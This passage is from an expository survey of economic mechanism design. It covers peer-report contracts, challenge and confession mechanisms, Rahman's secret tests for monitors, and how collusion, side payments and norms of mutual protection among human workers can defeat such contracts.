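The reports are honest in equilibrium but would not be after a deviation. If agent 2 shirks while agent 1 works, he still accuses her, because the bet depends on their joint output and his shirking has made low output more likely. An accusation under this contract therefore means only that somebody shirked, and if only one agent shirks, both lose their wages.

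In a larger team, Chandrasekher arranges the agents in a circle and has each report on the next. If anyone shirks, the last agent to report gains by accusing the first. The first agent expects this and so accuses the second, who then has a reason to accuse the third, and so on around the circle. Everyone therefore loses the safe wage if one agent shirks. This is a group penalty like Holmstrom's, but a team that works hard but is unlucky keeps its pay, because the penalty depends on the reports rather than on output.

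### Why the timing matters

If the agents reported simultaneously, two agents who had both worked might still accuse each other. An agent who expects to be accused gets 0.01 by accusing the other and 0 by praising her, so mutual accusation is an equilibrium of the reporting stage whether or not the agents worked. Agents who expected mutual accusation would have no reason to work. If they report in sequence, agent 1 can avoid this outcome by praising agent 2, who then prefers to praise her.

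With these numbers, mutual false accusation is not very plausible. If both agents worked, one prefers to accuse the other only if she is more than 98% sure that her colleague will accuse her. But if the principal raises the payment for answering an accusation from 0.01 to 0.5, the threshold falls to about 55%. The higher payment makes agents more willing to expose a friend, but also more willing to make a preemptive false accusation, so the order of the reports matters more.

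The agents must also report before they know the output. If they reported afterward, an agent who accused a colleague who gave praise would gain 3 when output was low and lose 1 when it was high, regardless of who had worked. The reports would then add nothing to what the principal could already see.

### The equilibrium that remains

The contract has a second equilibrium, in which both agents shirk and accuse each other. An agent who expects her colleague to shirk would get 0.01 for effort that costs her 1, so she shirks as well. The agents slightly prefer the equilibrium in which both work, but the principal cannot be sure they will play it.

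Chandrasekher proved that this problem is hard to avoid when two agents share one output that is either high or low. His result concerns contracts that treat the agents alike, make "both work" an equilibrium at first-best cost, and rule out collusion. He counts any equilibrium as collusive if somebody shirks and some agent still earns more than the outside option. Every such contract has an inefficient equilibrium. In the small example, ignoring payments of a cent or two, the argument is this:

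1. If "both shirk" is not to be an equilibrium, at least one agent must be willing to work alone, so the contract must pay a lone worker more than 1.
2. The chance of high output is 0.5 whichever agent worked, and the contract treats both agents' reports alike. The principal therefore cannot tell a lone worker from a lone shirker, and the agents can settle on reports that pay the shirker at least as much as the worker.
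3. The shirker then gets more than 1 without any effort, whereas he would keep only about 0.02 if he also worked. One agent working and the other shirking is now an equilibrium, and a collusive one.

Chandrasekher's own remedy is to charge agents a small fee for taking part. A fee of 0.015 would leave each agent with 0.005 if both work and −0.005 if both shirk, so agents who expected to shirk would not accept the contract. The fee works only if agents can lose a little money, which a bound of exactly 0 rules out. Agents who distrust each other might also refuse the contract, leaving the principal without a team.

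Another solution is to treat the agents differently. Suppose the principal pays agent 1 a bonus of 3.40 after high output, enough to make her work whatever agent 2 does. The principal pays agent 2 a wage of 1.02 regardless of output, unless agent 1 accuses him of shirking. If she accuses him, her pay falls by 0.01 after high output and rises by 0.03 after low output. Because she always works, low output is more likely if he shirks, and accusing him raises her expected pay only if he did. He expects her to accuse him if he shirks, so he works. The only equilibrium is then for both to work. Expected pay is $0.9\times3.40+1.02=4.08$, about twice the first-best cost but well below the 5.25 that Winter's unequal bonuses require without reports.

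This contract makes no use of agent 2's information about agent 1. Ichihashi and colleagues find a similar one-way structure in their model, in which agents' findings help the principal evaluate neighbouring tasks. An agent's findings help in judging others only once something else has induced her to work. The best contract therefore arranges peer monitoring as a chain, starting with the agent whose task the principal can most easily monitor itself. The principal can reduce the loss from this one-way structure by assigning the tasks randomly and confidentially, because the agents are then unsure who monitors whom.

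### A separate result for each agent

According to Chandrasekher, Ma's contract avoids the second equilibrium because the principal in Ma's model sees a separate signal of each agent's action. The earlier two-project example illustrates why separate signals help. Each project succeeds with probability 0.5 if its agent works and 0.25 if she shirks, and effort costs 1.

Suppose the principal pays each agent 0.05 in any case and another 1.02 unless her colleague accuses her. An agent who accuses her colleague loses 0.05 if his project succeeds and gains 0.03 if it fails. On average, the accusation loses her 0.01 if he worked and gains her 0.01 if he shirked. Her own effort doesn't change these amounts, because they depend only on whether his project succeeds.

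Each agent therefore does best by reporting honestly, whatever her colleague says about her. She receives the wage of 1.02 only if she works, so she works whatever her colleague does. This is the only equilibrium, and the agents can report in any order. Total pay is 2.14, compared with 4 for bonuses based on each agent's own result. An agent who works while her colleague shirks now keeps her wage, which the principal could not arrange when joint output was the only evidence.

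### Challenging what a colleague says about herself

Colleagues can also expose lies about private information. Suppose everyone in a team knows how hard the work is, but the principal doesn't. The principal could ask all of them and punish everyone if their answers differ. Honesty is then an equilibrium, but so is every lie on which the agents agree, as Moore and Repullo (1988) point out in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*. In their solution, one agent makes a claim, another can challenge it, and the first is then offered a choice that reveals the truth.

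For example, suppose agent 1's task costs her 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is hard. Agent 2 knows which it is, and the principal wants to pay agent 1 her actual cost.

1. Agent 1 says whether the task is easy or hard. If she says it is easy, she does it for 1 and the procedure ends.
2. If she says it is hard, agent 2 either agrees, in which case she does the task for 2, or challenges her.
3. After a challenge, agent 1 pays a fine of 1 and chooses whether to do the task for 1.5 or not at all. If she does it, agent 2 receives a reward of 1. If she declines, he pays a fine of 1.

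If the task is easy, agent 1 would accept 1.5 to do it after a challenge, so agent 2 gains by challenging a false claim that it is hard. The challenge would leave her with −0.5, whereas she gets 0 by telling the truth. If the task is hard, she would decline the offer, so agent 2 doesn't challenge her because he would lose money. Agent 1 can't deter him by threatening to decline even when the task is easy, because once challenged she would give up 0.5 by declining.

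Moore and Repullo prove that procedures of this kind can implement almost any rule for choosing outcomes in settings with money and complete information. When there are more than two agents, it is enough for each agent to have one colleague who knows their preferences. But these procedures depend on fines, so limited liability restricts their use.

Deterrence is harder when agents have only a rough idea of each other's costs. In Demski and Sappington's model of this case, the principal had to pay to remove the equilibrium in which both managers act as if their costs were high. Ma, Moore and Turnbull (1988), in *Stopping agents from "cheating"*, found a way to remove it at no cost to the principal. The principal offers one manager extra output levels, which she can choose to signal how much the other is cheating. Honest production is then the only equilibrium, and she doesn't use the extra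 levels in it.

In a variant from Glover, when manager A has high costs, manager B also has high costs with probability 0.8. The contract lets A produce a fraction $f < 1$ of the normal high-cost amount. If she does, her pay falls by just enough to offset the effort she saves, and she also receives a bet on B's output. Measured in utility, she gains $0.2f$ if B produces the high-cost amount and loses 0.8 if he produces the low-cost amount.

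If B is honest, the bet is worth

$$0.8\times0.2f-0.2\times0.8=-0.16(1-f),$$

which is negative, so A leaves it alone. If B always produces the high-cost amount, the bet is worth $0.2f$ and she takes it. She can profit even if B cheats only occasionally, by choosing an $f$ close enough to 1.

### Contracts that leave an agent without a best reply

When B cheats, A's gain of $0.2f$ grows as $f$ approaches 1, but at $f=1$ she produces the normal amount and there is no bet. Whatever fraction below 1 she chooses, a higher one would gain her more, so she has no best response. B's cheating therefore cannot be part of an equilibrium. This is a mathematical result, and it doesn't predict what the two managers would do.

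Jackson's *Implementation in Undominated Strategies* (1992) objected to such "tail-chasing" constructions, which were common in proofs at the time. In a cruder kind, which Moore and Repullo use in their general proof, each agent names an integer, and if the agents' announcements disagree in certain ways, whoever named the highest integer chooses the outcome. Any number loses to a higher one, so no equilibrium includes those disagreements. Moore and Repullo concede that their general mechanisms show "what is possible, not what is realistic".

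Jackson's *Implementation in Undominated Strategies* considers agents who avoid dominated strategies, meaning strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. If every mechanism is allowed, the principal can implement practically any rule that assigns outcomes to the agents' preferences. Without the mechanisms that rely on missing best replies, a rule that picks a single outcome in each case can be implemented only if it is strategy-proof, so that honesty is a dominant strategy. Few useful rules meet that standard, so most of the apparent power of these mechanisms came from the missing best replies.

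Glover mentions a possible reply to Jackson's criticism, that some real games are not worth playing, such as the game of chicken in the film *Rebel Without a Cause*. A manager might likewise stay honest to avoid a contest that nobody can play well. But Glover finds the criticism compelling if the purpose is to understand the contracts people actually use. This seems right, since a firm could hardly explain to its managers that they should be honest because they would otherwise have no best choice.

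Unique implementation does not always need an integer game. Brusco's (1997) *Implementing action profiles when agents collude* gives conditions under which a mechanism with a finite set of messages is enough. In the peer-report contract with separate projects, an agent also has a best reply to whatever a colleague does.

### Letting agents confess

*A Simpler Mechanism That Stops Agents from Cheating* (Glover, 1994) describes a mechanism for managers with private costs, in which a manager exposes her own lie instead of a colleague's. The principal adds one output level between the amounts meant for high-cost and low-cost managers, and sets the pay for it so that a manager prefers it to the high-cost amount only if her costs are low.

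This relies on the two types' different effort costs, as does the 1% cut in work for agents who report a hard task. Suppose one of these agents may instead do 1% more work for an extra 0.015. She gains 0.005 by accepting if her task is actually easy, whatever her colleague reports, and loses 0.005 if it is hard.

A manager who takes the offer is confessing, but the principal will not punish this because it has committed itself to the contract. In Glover's model, the mechanism removes the bad equilibrium in two rounds. In the first, each manager rules out lying without confessing, because confessing is always better. In the second, each manager expects the other to have ruled this out, which makes honesty better than lying and confessing. Nobody confesses in equilibrium. This requires less than a Nash equilibrium does, because each manager needs only to trust that the other will not choose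 an option that is worse in every case. The principal only approximates the second best, although it can come as close as it likes.

Glover and Arya later reinterpreted the mechanism as ordinary budgeting. A manager who pads her budget and then beats the target in effect admits the padding. This may be the most realistic mechanism in this literature, since managers already behave this way.

They also adapted the idea to hidden effort in 1995. Glover's example has two managers with separate projects, and effort costs 1. The probabilities for one manager are as follows.

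| Who works | Only she succeeds | Only her colleague succeeds | Both succeed | Neither succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Only she | 0.15 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Only her colleague | 0 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The cheapest contract that makes "both work" an equilibrium pays a manager 10 if she alone succeeds. When both work, her average pay is 1, which equals the cost of effort. If both shirk, each still expects 1 but bears no cost. A manager who worked while her colleague shirked would be left with only 0.5 after the cost of effort, so "both shirk" is also an equilibrium, and both managers prefer it. A bonus of 20 would remove this equilibrium by making work a dominant strategy, but it would double average pay.

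Under the confession mechanism, each manager forecasts her own result before it appears. She earns 0.01 for correctly forecasting success and 0.012 for correctly forecasting failure. A manager who works succeeds with probability 0.65 or 0.7, so she does better to forecast success. If she shirks, that probability is 0.5 and she does better to forecast failure, which amounts to confessing that she shirked.

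The bonus for being the only one to succeed depends on the colleague's forecast. It is 10.01 if he forecasts success and 20.01 if he forecasts failure. Once the managers have ruled out misleading forecasts, two strategies remain, and a manager's payoffs are these:

| | Colleague works and forecasts success | Colleague shirks and forecasts failure |
|---|---|---|
| She works and forecasts success | 0.008 | 2.008 |
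| She shirks and forecasts failure | 0.006 | 2.007 |

Working is better in both columns, so the only outcome left is that both agents work. The principal offers the larger bonus only when a colleague admits to shirking, so it never pays that bonus in equilibrium. Average total pay is 2.016, compared with 4 if the principal always offered the larger bonus.

This mechanism can help where peer reports cannot, because the managers don't need to see each other's effort. But it requires that a manager's own effort affect her result more than her colleague's effort does. The small example with one joint output does not meet this condition. When one agent works and the other shirks, both face the same 0.5 chance of high output. They would therefore make the same forecast, and the principal could not tell from it which of them had shirked.

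## What if observing a colleague takes effort that nobody can see?

In the small example, the peer-report contract fails if looking takes any effort. Both agents work in equilibrium, so agent 1 already knows what she would see. If the effort of looking lowers her payoff by 0.05, she is better off praising agent 2 without looking, so he can shirk and still receive her praise.

Rahman's *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) asks how a principal can pay a monitor to look when only the monitor knows whether he looked. In its opening example, Ann, a restaurant owner, hires Bob to check every night that the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one every night without counting. If she pays a bonus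 for reporting a match, he will report that every night instead, again without counting.

In Rahman's solution, Ann takes money from the till herself on some nights, without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights only if he reports no mismatch. Bob has to count to find out which report will earn him his pay.

Suppose counting costs Bob 1 and Ann takes money one night in ten. She pays him 10 for reporting a mismatch on a night when she took money, and 1.11 for reporting no mismatch on a night when she didn't. If Bob counts, he earns 2 on average, which leaves him 1 after the cost of counting. If he doesn't count, he also averages 1, whichever report he makes, so slightly higher payments would make him prefer to count. The payment for "no mismatch" is lower because that report is easier to guess correctly. If Ann paid the same wage for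 every correct report, she would have to pay 10 every night.

If a thief took money on a night when Ann took none, reporting the loss honestly would cost Bob his pay. He would still report it, because when he finds money missing, Ann probably took it. If thieves strike on 5% of the nights when Ann takes nothing, Bob expects 6.90 from reporting missing money and 0.34 from keeping quiet. But thefts make counting slightly less rewarding, so Ann has to raise both payments by about 5%.

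### Robinson and Friday

Rahman's main example has a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. Friday can work or shirk, and Robinson can monitor or rest. Working and monitoring each cost 1. Robinson then sees a good or bad signal and reports it to the principal, who sees neither the signal nor anyone's effort.

| Robinson | Friday | Robinson's cost | Friday's cost | Chance of a good signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
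| Monitors | Works | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Monitors | Shirks | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rests | Works | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rests | Shirks | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Monitoring produces nothing, so the principal would like Friday always to work and Robinson always to rest, but no contract can achieve this. If Robinson always rests, his reports contain no information about Friday's effort, and Friday shirks. Having Robinson monitor occasionally isn't enough if Friday always works, because Robinson then knows the answer in advance and reports "good" without looking. Friday therefore has to shirk sometimes, without Robinson knowing when.

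The principal arranges this through secret instructions, like the mediator's recommendations in the revelation principle.

1. It tells Robinson to monitor with probability $\sigma$, and otherwise to rest.
2. It independently tells Friday to work with probability $\mu$, and otherwise to shirk. Neither man hears the other's instruction.
3. They act, and Robinson reports what he saw.
4. The principal pays according to the instructions and the report.

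| Instructions | Report | Robinson's pay | Friday's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, work | Good | $1/\mu$ | $1/\sigma$ |
| Monitor, shirk | Bad | $1/(1-\mu)$ | 0 |
| Any other case | Either | 0 | 0 |

Let $\mu$ be 0.95 and $\sigma$ be 0.05. Robinson then gets 1.05 for correctly reporting work and 20 for correctly reporting shirking, while Friday gets 20 if Robinson sees him working. Robinson has these options when the principal tells him to monitor:

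| Robinson's choice | Pay if Friday works (95%) | Pay if Friday shirks (5%) | Average pay | After his cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor and report honestly | 1.05 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Rest and report "good" | 1.05 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rest and report "bad" | 0 | 20 | 1 | 1 |

Robinson gains nothing by resting and guessing. Monitoring and then lying would be worse, since he would make the effort and earn nothing. When the principal tells him to rest, no report earns him anything, so he rests.

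If the principal tells Friday to work, there is a 5% chance that Robinson is watching. Working therefore earns Friday $0.05\times20=1$ on average, which covers his cost, and shirking earns him nothing. If the principal tells him to shirk, working earns him nothing. Both men are indifferent at these exact amounts, so a cautious principal would pay a little more.

Robinson earns 2 for a job that costs him 1, because he could earn 1 by guessing and limited liability prevents the principal from fining him for a wrong guess. Ichihashi and colleagues find the same minimum payment in their model of related tasks. Even when the principal knows the answer to an agent's task, it must pay her twice her cost of effort, because she would still match the right answer half the time if she shirked.

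The example also suggests a problem with Alchian and Demsetz's view that the monitor should own the firm. If Robinson were the owner, he would have to pay Friday himself, so he would have no reason to confirm that Friday had worked. Rahman's monitor is instead an employee, like a security guard.

### Getting close to the best outcome

The principal can make monitoring and shirking as rare as it likes by raising the payments. Suppose Friday's work adds 4 to expected output, as the second agent's does in the small example. If the principal could see his effort, it would pay him 1 and keep 3. The table shows what the principal keeps under the secret instructions when it makes monitoring and shirking equally likely.

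| Chance of monitoring, and of shirking | Largest payment | Principal's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 10 | 2.50 |
| 5% | 20 | 2.75 |
| 1% | 100 | 2.95 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2.995 |

The principal never reaches 3, because at a probability of exactly zero Robinson never looks and Friday never works. Rahman calls an outcome virtually enforceable if the principal can enforce outcomes arbitrarily close to it. The outcome in which Friday always works and Robinson always rests is virtually enforceable but not enforceable. Rahman compares this with Gary Becker's economic theory of crime, in which a few police officers and very large penalties can keep crime close to zero.

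### What a cap on payments costs

Now suppose every payment must lie between 0 and 20. If Robinson monitors with probability $\sigma$, Friday can gain at most $20\sigma$ by working, and this has to cover his cost of 1. Robinson must therefore monitor at least 5% of the time. When the principal tells him to monitor, Robinson can instead rest and report "good", which is wrong only if Friday shirks. This saves Robinson 1 and loses him at most $20(1-\mu)$, so he will monitor only if Friday shirks at least 5% of the time.

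At these minimum rates the principal keeps 2.75, 0.25 less than if it could see Friday's effort. Of that loss, 0.15 comes from Friday's idle days, 0.05 from the effort of monitoring, and 0.05 from Robinson's rent.

The 5% minimum for shirking depends on the principal drawing the two instructions independently. Robinson is resting on 19 of every 20 days when Friday shirks, so on those days Friday's shirking doesn't test Robinson's monitoring. In the general version of Rahman's model, the principal can coordinate the secret instructions and tell Friday to shirk only on days when Robinson is told to monitor.

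| | Days with independent instructions | Days with coordinated instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Friday works, Robinson rests | 361 | 361 |
| Friday works, Robinson monitors | 19 | 19 |
| Friday shirks, Robinson monitors | 1 | 1 |
| Friday shirks, Robinson rests | 19 | 0 |
| Total | 400 | 381 |
| Principal's average payoff per day | 2.75 | 2.89 |

Under either arrangement, Robinson finds Friday shirking on one in 20 of the days when he monitors, and Friday has a 5% chance of being monitored when the principal tells him to work. The payments and both men's incentives are therefore the same. But with coordination, Friday shirks on only one day in 381, and nearly all of the remaining loss of 0.11 comes from the cost of monitoring and Robinson's rent.

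Rahman suggests that the principal could avoid even this lost work by secretly asking Friday to do something harmless, such as change the colour of his socks, and paying Robinson for reporting the colour correctly. This would work only if Robinson couldn't see the socks without also seeing whether Friday was working, because otherwise he could earn his pay without checking Friday's work.

### Who monitors the monitor?

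The general theorem covers any number of agents, each of whom may act, observe and report. A deviation is detectable if it would change the pattern of reports under some behaviour by the other agents. Rahman proves that an outcome is virtually enforceable, whatever the agents' preferences, if and only if every deviation from the instructions that make up the outcome is detectable. The behaviour that exposes a deviation can be rare and need not be part of the outcome. In the example, Friday's shirking is detectable because Robinson could monitor him.

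The theorem allows some deviations by the monitor to be undetectable. Suppose the principal asks a guard to patrol a warehouse, but the guard watches it on camera instead. If he sees exactly what he would have seen on patrol, his reports don't change, whatever anyone else does. The principal can't detect the substitution but doesn't need to, because thieves face the same risk of being caught. If the guard naps instead, his reports no longer depend on what happens in the warehouse, and the principal can catch him with a secret test.

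The proof repeats this argument. If the monitor has a profitable deviation that nobody can detect, the principal lets him do that instead, because it exposes the workers' deviations equally well. If he then has another such deviation from his new behaviour, the same reasoning applies. With finitely many actions, the process eventually reaches behaviour from which he has no profitable, undetectable deviation, so an endless series of monitors is unnecessary.

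If Robinson always reports "good" without looking, he is wrong when Friday shirks, and if he always reports "bad", he is wrong when Friday works. No single action by Friday exposes both habits, but Robinson doesn't know which action to expect. His pay therefore has to depend on Friday's secret instruction as well as on his own report.

The condition on workers fails if, for example, Friday can play solitaire in a way that looks to Robinson exactly like work, and always prefers it to working. No payments based on Robinson's reports would then make him work. Rahman shows that such cases are exceptional when an agent's colleagues have enough different actions and signals between them, because a deviation would then have to match the effects of honest work by coincidence.

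### Secret tests in practice

Rahman found similar arrangements in many organizations. The US Transportation Security Administration tested airport screeners by superimposing images of bombs on their screens and by smuggling weapons through checkpoints. Government Accountability Office investigators smuggled nuclear materials across the US border to test the patrols. Police departments dropped wallets containing marked money near officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. Retailers hired mystery shoppers, and employers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, included images whose quality they already knew among the tasks.

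An airport screener is much like a Robinson whose Friday always works. Real bombs are so rare that a screener who waves every bag through is almost always right, and the false images give the screener a reason to pay attention. In most of these cases the principal creates the test, as Ann does, so no worker has to shirk. The examples are good evidence that organizations use secret tests, but weaker evidence that they use Rahman's payments, which reward a correct report more when the answer is harder to guess. A test also fails if the monitor can tell it from the real thing, because a screener who learns to recognize the false images can pass every test and still miss a bomb.

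### Objections and replies

The scheme's reliance on large, rare payments is a weakness. Rahman replies that virtual enforcement is a benchmark for what a principal could approach if the limits on pay were looser. He also proves a version for limited payments, in which the gain from each deviation cannot exceed the payment limit multiplied by how much the deviation changes the reports. However, his agents are risk-neutral, and a risk-averse Robinson would want extra pay for the risk in a job that usually pays 1.05 and occasionally pays 20.

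The two men can also defeat the contract by talking. If Friday tells Robinson his instruction, Robinson can report it without looking, and Friday can then shirk even when his instruction is to work. Rahman points out that Robinson need not believe him, so there is still an equilibrium in which they share nothing. He also gives a variant of the contract that pays Friday if Robinson reports "good" when the instruction was to shirk, which gives Friday a reason to mislead Robinson. But Robinson can still buy the information, and Rahman concedes that no contract can prevent this with only two agents. He says that a third agent would make prevention possible.

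Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, calls the scheme ingenious but warns of corruption between the principal and the monitored agent. For example, a police chief might protect a corrupt officer by claiming afterwards that the bribe the officer took was an authorized test. Hiring a second monitor to watch the first, a third to watch the second, and so on does no better in Strulovici's model. A monitor will refuse a bribe only if exposing the culprit earns him at least as much as the culprit would pay to avoid punishment. If investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing and nobody values honesty for its own sake, the stakes have to keep rising along the chain, and no limited budget can pay for honest monitoring.

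The principal may cheat. When Robinson correctly reports that Friday shirked, the principal owes him 20 but could avoid paying by denying that it had told Friday to shirk. If nobody can verify the instructions, Rahman proposes letting Friday decide at random whether to work and then report what he did. The principal pays Robinson when the two reports agree. Friday's pay leaves him indifferent between working and shirking, so he is willing to choose with the right probabilities but has no positive reason to. Because Friday doesn't know when Robinson is monitoring, he cannot choose to shirk only on those days, so the principal is back to 2.75.

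The contract also has an equilibrium in which both men ignore their instructions: Friday always shirks, and Robinson always rests and reports "bad". When Robinson's instruction is to monitor, he still earns 1 on average, because the principal pays him 20 whenever it has also told Friday to shirk. Friday earns nothing whatever he does. With the payments in the example, both men are exactly as well off as in the intended equilibrium, but the principal gets no work. Rahman acknowledges that contracts that rely on communication always have equilibria of this kind.

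Ichihashi and colleagues avoid this problem by randomizing who does which task. Suppose each of two agents has a usual task, and effort costs 1. Nine times in ten the principal gives them their usual tasks and pays nothing. One time in ten it secretly gives both agents the same task, chosen at random from their two usual tasks.

- An agent who receives her colleague's usual task knows that they are both working on it. The principal pays her for agreeing with its own information, enough to make her work whatever her colleague does.
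- An agent who receives her usual task cannot tell whether her colleague has it too. If he does, she earns slightly more than 40 for agreeing with him. She knows that he would be working in that case, so the chance of this bonus makes her work as well.

Effort is then the only reasonable outcome, and nobody has to shirk. The principal's loss is the duplicated work, which it can make as rare as it likes by raising the bonus. Average pay then approaches 2 per agent. Like Rahman's contract, this one depends on secrecy and on large, rare payments. Ichihashi and colleagues name both as practical obstacles.

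### Permission to shirk as a reward

In Rahman's contract, Friday is secretly told to shirk in order to test the monitor. Vong (2025), in *Dynamic mediation and moral hazard*, shows that such instructions can be useful even when there is no monitor. In Vong's model, a worker serves a new client each period, and everyone sees whether the result is good or bad. The firm cannot pay bonuses, but it can send the worker and the client private messages. A client who expects too little effort turns the worker away.

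For example, suppose the worker gets 1 on a day when a client accepts him and he works, 2 if he is accepted and shirks, and 0 if the client turns him away. The result is good with probability 0.9 if he works and 0.5 if he shirks. A client gains 1 on average if the worker works and loses 4 if he shirks, so the client accepts him only if he is at least 80% likely to work.

Without private messages, the only way to motivate the worker is for future clients to turn him away after bad results. Shirking gains him 1 and makes a bad result 40 percentage points more likely, so he must lose 2.5 in future business for each bad result. Even if he always works, one result in ten is bad, so he loses 0.25 a day on average and can earn at most 0.75 a day.

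The firm can do better by secretly telling the worker, on one day in five while his standing is at its highest, that he may shirk without consequences. He gets 2 on such a day and 0.75 on the others, after allowing for punishments, so the most he can earn on average rises to 1. The client doesn't know which kind of day it is and still accepts him. If the worker himself chose at random when to shirk, he would have to be indifferent between working and shirking, so he would gain nothing from the chance to shirk.

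These permissions make the job more valuable to the worker. Because he then has more to lose, fewer rejections are enough to keep him working. Clients can gain too, because they turn away a hard-working but unlucky worker less often. Vong proves that if the worker is patient enough, the firm's best policy can leave both the worker and the average client better off than without mediation. In an earlier version, *Mediated Repeated Moral Hazard* (Vong, 2024), he suggests that a manager could give permission by telling the worker that nobody will evaluate today's performance, or by being busy elsewhere.

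The permissions come early in the relationship, while the worker's standing is high. Eventually he has enough bad luck to lose that standing for good, and after that private messages serve no purpose. Some of the loss from rejections remains however patient the worker is. Rahman's principal can get as close as it likes to the best outcome by raising its payments without limit, but Vong's firm can't do this because it makes no payments.

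## What if the agents lie together, or threaten whoever reports?

An equilibrium protects the principal only against agents who deviate alone. Under the peer-report contract in the small example, two agents who work and praise each other each keep 0.02 after the cost of effort. If both shirked and still praised each other, each would keep 1.02, and the principal would pay 2.04 for an expected output of 2.

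In a single period this plan fails, because agent 2, who reports last, gains 2.2 on average by accusing agent 1 once she has praised him. The agents can collude only if something makes him keep quiet. Glover distinguishes several ways in which agents coordinate against a principal:

- They may settle on an equilibrium that the principal didn't intend, such as both shirking when each is promised a bonus of 2.5. This tacit coordination needs no promises, because neither agent gains by deviating alone.
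- They may make a side contract, an agreement that some outsider or social code enforces. Each can then commit to act against her own interest, and money can change hands.
- They may keep an unenforced promise because they will work together again, and breaking it would cost them later.

A payment scheme that prevents tacit coordination can still be vulnerable to side contracts. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the principal made honesty a dominant strategy by basing each agent's pay on her colleague's report. An agent who falsely claims a hard task then loses 0.005 but raises her colleague's pay by 1.67. Neither agent would lie without an agreement, but if they can make a binding one, both will always claim a hard task.

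### Side contracts

Side payments also let the agents exploit the peer-report contract at the principal's expense. Suppose both agents shirk, agent 1 praises agent 2, and agent 2 accuses agent 1. Agent 2 collects 3.22 on average, which they split, so the two shirkers share the reward meant for exposing shirking.

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985 working paper, published in a journal in 1986) considers a principal, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor samples the worker's pieces and tells the principal how many are faulty. If the principal can see every payment between the two, it can get truthful reports cheaply by paying the supervisor a fixed wage, because he then gains nothing by lying. But if they can pay each other secretly and the principal has only the report to go on, they will submit whichever report brings in the most money and split the money. Since the supervisor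 can always understate the faults, careful work no longer raises their income, and the principal gains nothing from employing him at any wage.

This is an extreme case. If the principal also observes something related to quality, it can tie the supervisor's pay to that. Tirole adds that the secret payments are usually favours rather than money. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers. Long acquaintance makes favours easier to repay, which may be one reason organizations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts.

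A worker can also pay the supervisor not to look at all. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added this possibility to Tirole's model and found that the principal can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information at a low cost.

Collusion also weakens the bets that check one agent's report against another's. Without collusion, these bets make honesty free on average even if the agents' information is only slightly correlated. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) shows that when agents who share a public good can collude, the principal can no longer reach the first best, and a slight correlation is worth only slightly more than none. It also proves a counterpart of the revelation principle: the principal loses nothing by considering only contracts that leave the agents no collusive agreement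 worth making.

### Putting one agent in charge

If the agents will make side contracts anyway, the principal can let one of them hire the other. *Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998) studies an architect who draws up a plan and a builder who carries it out. The builder can tell from the plan whether the architect worked, but nobody else can see the builder's effort. Neither has any money at the start.

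In the small example, the builder works only if he gets a bonus of 2.5 after high output. If the agents could not collude, the principal could pay the architect 1.11 after high output unless the builder said that she had shirked. Average pay would be 3.25. But the builder's pay doesn't depend on what he says about her, so an architect who has shirked can buy his silence with part of her bonus.

Suppose the principal instead pays the builder 3.61 after high output, pays the architect nothing, and asks for no reports. The builder promises the architect 1.11 out of his bonus if her plan is good, which leaves him 2.5, enough to make him work. After all costs he expects 1.25 if both work, 0.81 if only one of them does, and 0.72 if neither does, so he wants the architect to work. Average pay is still 3.25. Letting the builder pay the architect has removed the cost of collusion, and the principal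 pays less than the 4.5 it would need if neither agent could see the other's effort.

With other numbers, collusion does raise the cost. Baliga and Sjöström prove that even then, no scheme based on public reports beats the best form of delegation. The builder is usually the right agent to put in charge, because he can judge the architect's work. But if a good plan is expensive and makes the builder much more productive, he may be tempted to save money on it. The principal should then put the architect in charge or pay both. The architect has her own reason to draw a good plan, since it reduces the bonus the builder needs.

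*Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (Laffont and Martimort, 1997) considers colluding agents who each know only their own costs. Baliga and Sjöström report that if the principal has to treat the agents alike, delegation is strictly better in this model than contracting with each agent centrally.

Secrecy can do better than delegation. If the principal pays secret, random wages that are sometimes zero, an agent who has promised a bribe can always claim that he received nothing. If reports are secret, nobody can check whether a bribed colleague kept quiet. However, Baliga and Sjöström doubt that a court could enforce random wages. A principal who receives secret reports can also collude, by persuading the builder to send whatever report reduces the architect's pay.

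### Norms of mutual protection

Agents can defeat a contract that rewards informers without conspiring. In *Information extraction and norms of mutual protection*, Bisin and Guaitoli (2012) add an informal second contract to one much like the peer-report contract. The second contract punishes anyone who informs on a colleague and compensates anyone who is informed on. Each agent does better by joining, whatever the others decide. Once everyone has joined, they all shirk and vouch for one another. In the small example, agent 2 gains 2.2 by informing on agent 1 when both have shirked, so a penalty slightly above 2.2 would silence him.

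Bisin and Guaitoli interpret the second contract as a social norm. They point to police officers who cover for colleagues and schoolchildren who despise tattletales. Another example is the code of silence in Italian trade unions in the 1970s. The Red Brigades killed Guido Rossa, the first union member to break it, in 1979.

Norms may be harder to defeat than bribes. The architect and the builder have no money, so they can promise each other little, but they can still shun a colleague. However, Bisin and Guaitoli construct their norm as a response to a fixed contract and don't fully work out what a principal who expected the norm would offer instead.

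### Repeated dealings

Now suppose the principal offers the peer-report contract every period, with no fixed end. Both agents shirk and praise each other, and each collects about 1 per period for no effort. If agent 2 accuses agent 1, he gains 2.2 once and their collusion ends. From then on both earn almost nothing, whether they work or accuse each other.

Let the discount factor $\delta$ be the value today of 1 received next period. Agent 2 stays loyal if the future income he would lose is worth at least 2.2:

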